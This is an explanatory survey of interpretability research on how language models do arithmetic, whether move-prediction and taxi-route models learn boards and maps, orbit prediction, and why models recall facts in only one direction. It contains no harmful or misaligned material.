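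Suppose three neurons are active for 226 − 68, and each adds 2 to the score of every number that fits its pattern. The values and the last two patterns are invented:

| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Each pattern also fits other numbers, but only 158 fits all three. If these are the only candidates, softmax gives 158 a probability of 71 percent. If each neuron added 4, the probability would be 95 percent.

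Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to compare each neuron's activity with a list of such patterns. It matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, though it counted any overlap of at least 60 percent as a match. The researchers had made the list by inspecting neurons, so another list might describe the same neurons differently.

Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. Accuracy stayed as high as it did partly because several other types of neuron still supported the correct answer.

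Llama 3 8B's wrong answers don't seem to come from a shortage of neurons whose patterns match the problem. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score. Some neurons also fail to fire on problems that fit their pattern.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in its training, so the researchers could trace how the mechanism developed. The earliest copy they found to be good at arithmetic came from step 23,000, and the final heuristics appeared gradually between then and step 143,000. At every stage they examined, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

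### Addition as rotation

A small network trained only on arithmetic can develop differently. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the rest, so it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

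By then the network was using the Clock method of adding angles. For a number a and a frequency k, it computes cos(ka) and sin(ka), and it combines the values for two numbers through standard trigonometric identities:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

sin(k(a + b)) = sin(ka) cos(kb) + cos(ka) sin(kb)

Each candidate answer c then receives the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. A single frequency barely separates some wrong candidates from the correct answer. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 with k = 2π · 14/113, but it scores −0.99 with k = 2π · 35/113. The network used five frequencies, with multipliers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the one off by 8 would score about 1.4.

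Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The rotation mechanism grew while the network still relied on memorised pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped once weight decay, a penalty on large weights, began to remove the memorised pairs. Without such a penalty, this jump didn't happen.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the result to multiplication modulo a prime. Small transformers represent each number as a power of a fixed base, so multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ modulo 7, so their product is 3⁵, or 5.

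In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that pretrained language models, which have to learn far more than one operation, also add by rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations for a number a with nine terms: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because moving around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix.

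Researchers tested whether GPT-J adds using helix-shaped representations of numbers by giving it a problem with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations. Inserting the activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the helix fitted to those activations raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

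Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify how the MLP layers combine the two helices. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

### An approximate sum and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network, traced which of its components led to an answer, and tested the result by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and includes a component for results near 92. The other includes a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a result ending in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

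The circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account could supply both the approximate sum and its last digit. On a circle with period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Adding these angles gives 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of up to 10° leaves every number from 93 to 97 possible. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so 5 is still the nearest digit with the same error. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether Claude's paths work this way.

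The researchers also found the component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active outside ordinary sums. In a list of academic references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this component with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which a memorised list of written sums could not explain.

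When asked how it had arrived at 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same components as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude's explanation doesn't match its computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic without such guidance. Predicting the usual explanation of a sum lowers the pretraining loss whether or not that explanation describes how the network computes the sum.

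The mismatch doesn't always occur. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an intermediate result the researchers found inside the network. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only part of the computation.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. The two groups agree on the general route from attention heads to later MLP layers, but they describe the neurons in those layers differently. If a neuron fires whenever a sum ends in 3, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could treat it as part of a circle with period 10. Switching the neuron off would harm the same sums in either case, so knockout experiments of this kind can't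 show which description is right.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how such neurons work together. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output is like an arrow with a fixed direction and a length that depends on its activation. The arrows in a group combine into one arrow, whose angle gives the sum's position on that group's circle. Together the neurons carry out the rotation, with each following a partial rule.

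Switching off these 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent. This is strong evidence that the two accounts are compatible, at least in one layer of one model. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the later layers turn the sum into an answer, and neurons that respond to a range such as 150 to 180 may help do this.

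The same neurons handle questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers moved the relevant activations into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The same procedure produced the correct sum for 63 percent of the month questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, so the error in those cases was in converting the sum to a month.

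The researchers who reported the results on rotation also changed the periodic structure and observed the effect on the answers. Periodic patterns alone would be much weaker evidence of a method for addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM better than chance.

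Fu and colleagues also trained models on addition from scratch. When numbers took up several tokens, the models developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, whether they developed these representations depended on the optimisation procedure.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), another follow-up, tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. In three Llama 3 models, the researchers found a set of neurons shared across problems written as symbols, words and Python code. Accuracy still varied, with Llama 3 8B solving 97 percent of multiplications in code but only 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. When a model solved a problem in code or words but failed in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over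 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures arise within a shared mechanism. However, many of the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already readable, so the copying may only supply a finished answer and not show why the first attempt failed.

### Whether reliable heuristics are an algorithm

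Suppose a model's estimate of a sum is always off by less than 5, and the model always gets the last digit right. Only one number less than 5 away from the estimate has that last digit, so it must be the correct sum. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives the right answer whenever both conditions hold, so it seems reasonable to call this procedure an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues avoid that term for the mechanism they found because it makes mistakes and consists of many separately learned rules.

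A mechanism that looks more like an algorithm isn't necessarily more reliable. GPT-J represents numbers on a helix but answered only 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums correctly, compared with 98 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A method that fits either description may still fail on longer numbers; for example, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 doesn't directly help with a ten-digit sum.

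Long sums also require carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the units column to 11. The value arriving from the right is

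14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is the whole part of this number, 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations follow the continuous value, and they treat the model's estimate as the true value plus random noise. A little noise leaves the carry unchanged when the value is 1.51, but can change it from 1 to 2 when the value is 1.98. As this predicts, wrong digits clustered where the value was close to a whole number, and they were often off by one. Probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a wrong one.

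Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models without tools and found that noisy carries did not explain the errors. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent expected by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this effect.

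### Writing out the sum or using a calculator

These experiments examine what a network computes in a single pass, so they don't show what a model can't compute over many passes. A model that writes out its steps can start with the units, as people do on paper, and record each carry before it needs it. Later passes can then read the carry from the text instead of estimating it from columns not yet added. If Claude worked this way, it would be following the schoolbook method it described, although each one-digit sum would still depend on mechanisms inside the network.

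A model with access to a calculator only has to copy the numbers correctly and request the right operation. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations.

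## Whether predicting game moves and taxi routes teaches the board and the map

A list of moves in a board game doesn't show the board, although the position on the board determines which moves are legal. A program for the game would store the position and update it after every move. Researchers can train a network to predict the next move from such lists alone, then test whether it reconstructs the board.

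Researchers often call such a reconstruction a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose using the term only when the network represents the state of the world internally and computes its output from that representation. The representation also must not follow trivially from the data or the task. If the input were a picture of the board, for example, finding the board in the network's activations would reveal nothing about what it had learned.

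### Othello from move lists

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change many squares, but the game record lists only the square where the player put the disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move records of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. Nothing in the input indicates that two squares are neighbours, or that there is a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

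On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the team removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

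A probe could read the board from the network's activations. In the best layer, it was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. Wrong and missing moves averaged 0.12 per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

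The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, with an average of 0.06 errors. No training game led to such a board, so the network can't have memorised which moves go with it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves.

### "Mine", "yours" and many local rules

The successful probe was itself a small network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the errors came from the labels. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, a linear probe's accuracy rose from at most 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

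Because the rules are the same for both players, a network that encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" can use the same computation on every turn. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so no single direction in the activations represents black. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong description. Using the "mine" and "yours" description, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour in the network's representation by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, after which the network's move predictions had an average of 0.10 errors.

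Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board move by move in one pass, as a program would. Other researchers examined its neurons in 2024 and argued that it combines many local heuristics, much as Llama 3 does in arithmetic. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 with discs already on B4 and C4. It shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" on the internal board. The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The rule applies only to these squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for the whole board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a general algorithm.

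These heuristics may be how the network computes its internal board, so they are compatible with the evidence for one. But the board doesn't explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. When few empty squares are left and most of them are legal, a simpler rule may be enough to predict the moves. Interventions on the internal board still worked in late positions, so the network probably uses several mechanisms at once.

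The result holds for more than one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and found the layout of the board in all of them.

### A test that looks beyond the next move

A model can predict legal moves well without keeping track of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of Connect-4 played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. Every column is a legal choice until it is full, so a model that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions.

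They therefore designed a test for worlds that can be written as a finite automaton, which consists of a list of states and a table showing where each token leads from each state. A program can follow such a world with one line:

```
position = streets[position][turn]
```

The test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. In the smallest automaton that describes a set of sequences, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so for any two different states, some continuation is legal from only one of them.

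Suppose a street has four intersections, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A taxi starts at 1, and each E or W moves it one intersection east or west. Driving past either end is illegal.

| Route so far | Position | Legal next turns | Continuing with E, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | E or W | Legal, ends at 4 |
| E, E, W | 2 | E or W | Legal, ends at 4 |
| E, E | 3 | E or W | Illegal, leaves the street |

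A model that has learned the street should accept the same continuations after E as after E, E, W, because both routes end at intersection 2. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. The model should also accept different continuations after E than after E, E, which ends at intersection 3. They call this distinction. The legal next turns are the same at both intersections, so telling them apart requires looking at least two turns ahead.

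A model whose next-turn predictions are exactly right after every possible route must have recovered the whole automaton. But a model can be right 99 percent of the time without having recovered it, as the Connect-4 example shows.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The team applied the test to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers took the endpoints from real taxi rides and generated the routes in several ways, including shortest paths and random walks. They trained transformers from scratch on these sequences and also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The results below are percentages, and the last column gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid when random legal moves replaced 10 percent of the model's choices:

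| Model and training data | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | Almost 100 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Taxi, random walks | Almost 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 95 | 0 | 27 | 5 |
| Othello, random games | Almost 100 | 98 | 100 | 97 |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of origin and destination. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so the training data had no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 51 percent of its routes valid even when the researchers replaced 75 percent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

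The random-walk model still failed half of the compression tests. The team also had it generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew a map that fit as many of these routes as possible, adding a false street only where a route required one. Some streets on this map ran in a different direction from their compass label, and some passed over others. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

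### A correct map and a lost position

A wrong turn can come from a bad map or from losing track of the taxi's position on a good one. Outputs alone can't show which, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. At intersections left out of its training, a probe given the model's state and a turn identified the next intersection 89.2 percent of the time.

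They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model's next turn led from the new position to the destination. Inserting a random intersection had this effect only 8 percent of the time. The model therefore contains a largely correct map and uses it.

The model makes mistakes because it has to represent thousands of intersections with far fewer dimensions, so their codes overlap. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest, but it becomes much weaker when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up only 0.1 percent of training states but 5.4 percent of states in the map-drawing test. In these states, the code for another intersection can be stronger, and the model may output a turn that is legal only there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened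 the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so a model that confuses two of them has lost its position but can often still give a legal next turn. The one-line program above never has this problem, because its stored position stays exact however long the ride lasts.

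The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, where both routes in a pair ended at the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the model's activations for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The continuations had led into the long, distant rides where the model tends to get lost. A low compression score therefore doesn't show that a model confuses the routes' endpoints.

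The test is also strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and counted the pair as a failure if any turn in any continuation had a probability below 1 percent after the other route. If each continuation had an independent 2 percent chance of failing this way, 45 percent of pairs would fail. A transformer can still pass, since the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98 percent.

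Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a more limited goal for chess models. They require only that a model's moves always be legal, not that it be able to produce every legal move. They test this by searching for legal games after which the model's next move is illegal.

Another objection, raised in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), is that the original taxi models saw their data only once, which was generally too little for performance to level off. The paper's own models have 48 narrow layers and went through the data six times. Beckmann and colleagues found that 96.7 percent of rides from a random-walk model with the same dimensions had no illegal turn. Its compression score was 0.523, almost the same as the larger model's 0.524.

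The original conclusion that the map is incoherent still looks right for the model trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 percent of the intersections from its activations, and their probe found the next intersection in only 23.5 percent of cases. Narrow training data seem to be the main cause, since all the random-walk models they examined had much better maps.

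### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

Knowing how planets move is useful for more than predicting their next position. It should also help with related questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems, using 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of planetary positions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation on new orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict forces, which follow Newton's law of gravitation:

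F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team used symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas that fit a set of numbers, to describe the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the force examples were enough for a learner that already had the right quantities.

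The planet's mass, m₁, was unusually hard to infer from its trajectory, because a planet much lighter than the sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

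They used a related method on Othello, fine-tuning models on small sets of examples in which each board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board, and should tell different boards apart. The models often failed. They were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it sometimes produced a board with some wrong discs but the same legal moves.

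This is consistent with the Othello-GPT probes, because a network can represent the board, and even use it to choose moves, while fine-tuning on a few examples relies on other information in the activations. Training on moves also helped on some new tasks. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer trained on this task from scratch.

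### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

A model can predict an orbit perfectly without computing a force. On a circular orbit, a planet moves through the same angle θ in every time step. If r(n) is its position relative to the sun at step n, then

r(n+1) = 2 cos θ · r(n) − r(n−1)

A model can measure θ from earlier positions and apply it again. Newton's laws give another formula, which is accurate for short time steps:

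r(n+1) ≈ 2r(n) − r(n−1) − (Δt)² · GM · r(n)/|r(n)|³

M is the sun's mass and Δt is the length of a step. On a circular orbit, θ² equals GM(Δt)²/|r|³, so for short steps the two formulas give nearly the same position and loss. The second formula already contains the planet's acceleration, which gives the force when multiplied by the planet's mass. Finding the force from the first would take further calculations. A model could therefore predict orbits with low error using either method, just as a model that makes legal turns may have a good map, a poor one, or a good map but have lost track of its position.

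In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had not learned forces. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors. Even after training, the vectors reflected the true positions only roughly. This makes it hard to work out the distance r, which is needed to calculate the force.

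Liu and colleagues then trained models on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to stop errors from building up. A model that saw up to 100 previous positions encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, but encoded the forces less accurately. This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When the researchers limited the model to the last two positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately.

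The evidence comes from probes without interventions, so we don't know whether the models used these quantities to make their predictions. Limiting the models to two positions also builds in knowledge of physics, because in Newton's theory a planet's current position and velocity determine its path. The ellipse models predicted better than the models that encoded forces, since a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse models.

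### Tests on larger models

These studies mostly used small models trained on a single kind of data. Language models are trained on many different texts about maps, games and physics, and can write out intermediate steps. Vafa and colleagues tested some language models in their 2024 study, using puzzles about how to seat three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. Its answers matched across all the statements tried in only 21 percent of cases, though each case had up to five statements and a single mismatch counted as a failure.

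In 2025 they also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and asked for the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. They told the models that the data came from a planet orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise this themselves. All three models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models.

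Large models do better when asked to update a state. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on 35 games by asking for the position that follows a move. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a completely correct position every time in a variant of reversi, a game almost identical to Othello, and 85 percent of the time in chess. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 percent in the reversi variant and 15 percent in chess. These tests come from general game playing, where the player receives the rules in writing, so they measure how well a model applies known rules, whereas Othello-GPT had to infer the rules from lists of moves.

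## Why models recall facts in one direction, and what fine-tuning on new facts does

A model has to learn facts such as who directed a film from text that mentions them, because it can't work them out from a rule, as a network can work out a board position from the moves. The form of that text strongly affects whether the model can later answer questions about those facts.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short texts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate texts, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 different wordings per order. The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3 model on wordings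 it had not seen. These are its percentages of correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent score is partly due to requiring a word-for-word match, which is harder for a description than for a name. On reversed questions about the first group, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 1 failed too, and training on more than ten times as much data did not help.

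The team also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for each parent's child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not published the training data and the pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama 1 base models, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

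### Why the reverse does not follow

Let A be the name and B the description. When the name comes first, the loss on the sentence is, leaving out the words in between,

−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Training therefore makes the description more likely to follow the name. Answering the reversed question requires the probability of the name given the description, P(A | B), which isn't in this loss. In the last layer, for example, the vector for "Daphne" moves towards the representation of the context at the start of a text, not towards that of a context containing the film's title.

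A left-to-right model gives separate probabilities to the texts "A is B" and "B is A", and nothing in its computation forces them to agree. Bayes' rule would link the two directions only if the model's probabilities came from a single joint distribution over people and films. Training on one text could still have improved both probabilities, since the same weights compute both. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update stores information about B with A but not information about A with B, because the gradient depends only on the current prediction and not on questions that may come later. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives the correct answer to a reversed question the same score as every wrong answer.

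A database needs only one entry for both questions:

```
films = [("Daphne Barrington", "A Journey Through Time")]
titles = [t for n, t in films if n == "Daphne Barrington"]
names = [n for n, t in films if t == "A Journey Through Time"]
```

GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the prompt states it. Attention heads can then copy the name from the prompt, so the weights have to store only a general method for reversing statements. Texts often repeat a fact in the opposite order, so next-token prediction probably rewards learning such a method. Smaller models may lack it. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested models on father-son relationships stated in the prompt. GPT-2 strongly favored the wrong name, while the larger Mistral-7B did better.

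*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It conjectures that models fail to reverse facts because they represent the same person or thing differently as a subject they read and as an answer they predict, and because their representations of different concepts interfere. Models designed to avoid both problems learned to reverse facts, but the designs relied on knowing in advance where the concepts appeared in each sentence.

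People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which a person recalls something well in one direction and no better than chance in the other.

### Training in both directions

The simplest remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept whole. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" would become "film the directed Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation as standard training, these models did far better on reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with 30 wordings showed that rewording is not enough if the order stays the same.

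Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. A masked language model such as BERT reads a whole sentence with some tokens hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. A left-to-right model can get similar practice from examples that first show a sentence with a gap and then the complete sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared both methods with ordinary next-token training. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that each model answered correctly:

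| Facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with gaps | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | Near 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | Near 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | Near 0 |

When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0 in all these cases. The models therefore had to learn to predict that name from the rest of the sentence to answer the reversed question.

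*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most earlier tests did not rule out the possibility that the model had not learned that relations such as "father" and "son" are inverses. Coda-Forno and colleagues' study of artificial relations makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Of 40,000 possible sequences, the training data left out only the reversed versions of 200 facts, so it included an average of 990 examples of each relation's inverse. The model trained on next-token prediction still failed on the 200 reversals left out of the data.

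The successful models also seem to work differently from the database. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish the step between them from the step to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries for each fact, one for each direction, although a more complex link between them remains possible.

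### How much of the problem remains in later models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the answer. If the model usually supplied the answer, by completing the sentence or in reply to a question, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked about the fact without the passage, both in the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

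Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded for direct questions and 74 percent for reversed ones. With a chain of thought, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5's gap can't be compared directly with GPT-4's much larger one in the celebrity test, because the facts and the scoring differ too much. Facts from Wikipedia may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training data, which Berglund and colleagues expected to mask the problem in large corpora.

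In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But when Oasis is among the options, a model can check whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, which is the order it learned. A correct choice therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the reverse association. A chain of thought could help in the same way if the model lists some bands and checks each one.

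By the same test, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most visited. But without a chain of thought, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the most visited. Many of its errors about obscure subjects therefore involve facts it can complete in their original context.

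In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) suggest why common facts can displace rare ones. If a corpus mentions that brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as that brand B's are blue, an imperfect model may learn that shoes are red whatever the brand, because this is enough to achieve a low loss. As a remedy, they found the false answers to which a base model gave the highest probability, then used DPO to train it to prefer the true answers, alongside ordinary next-token prediction. On PopQA, a test that includes many rare facts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 13.1 to 37.7 percent, compared with 30.0 percent after continued next-token training alone.

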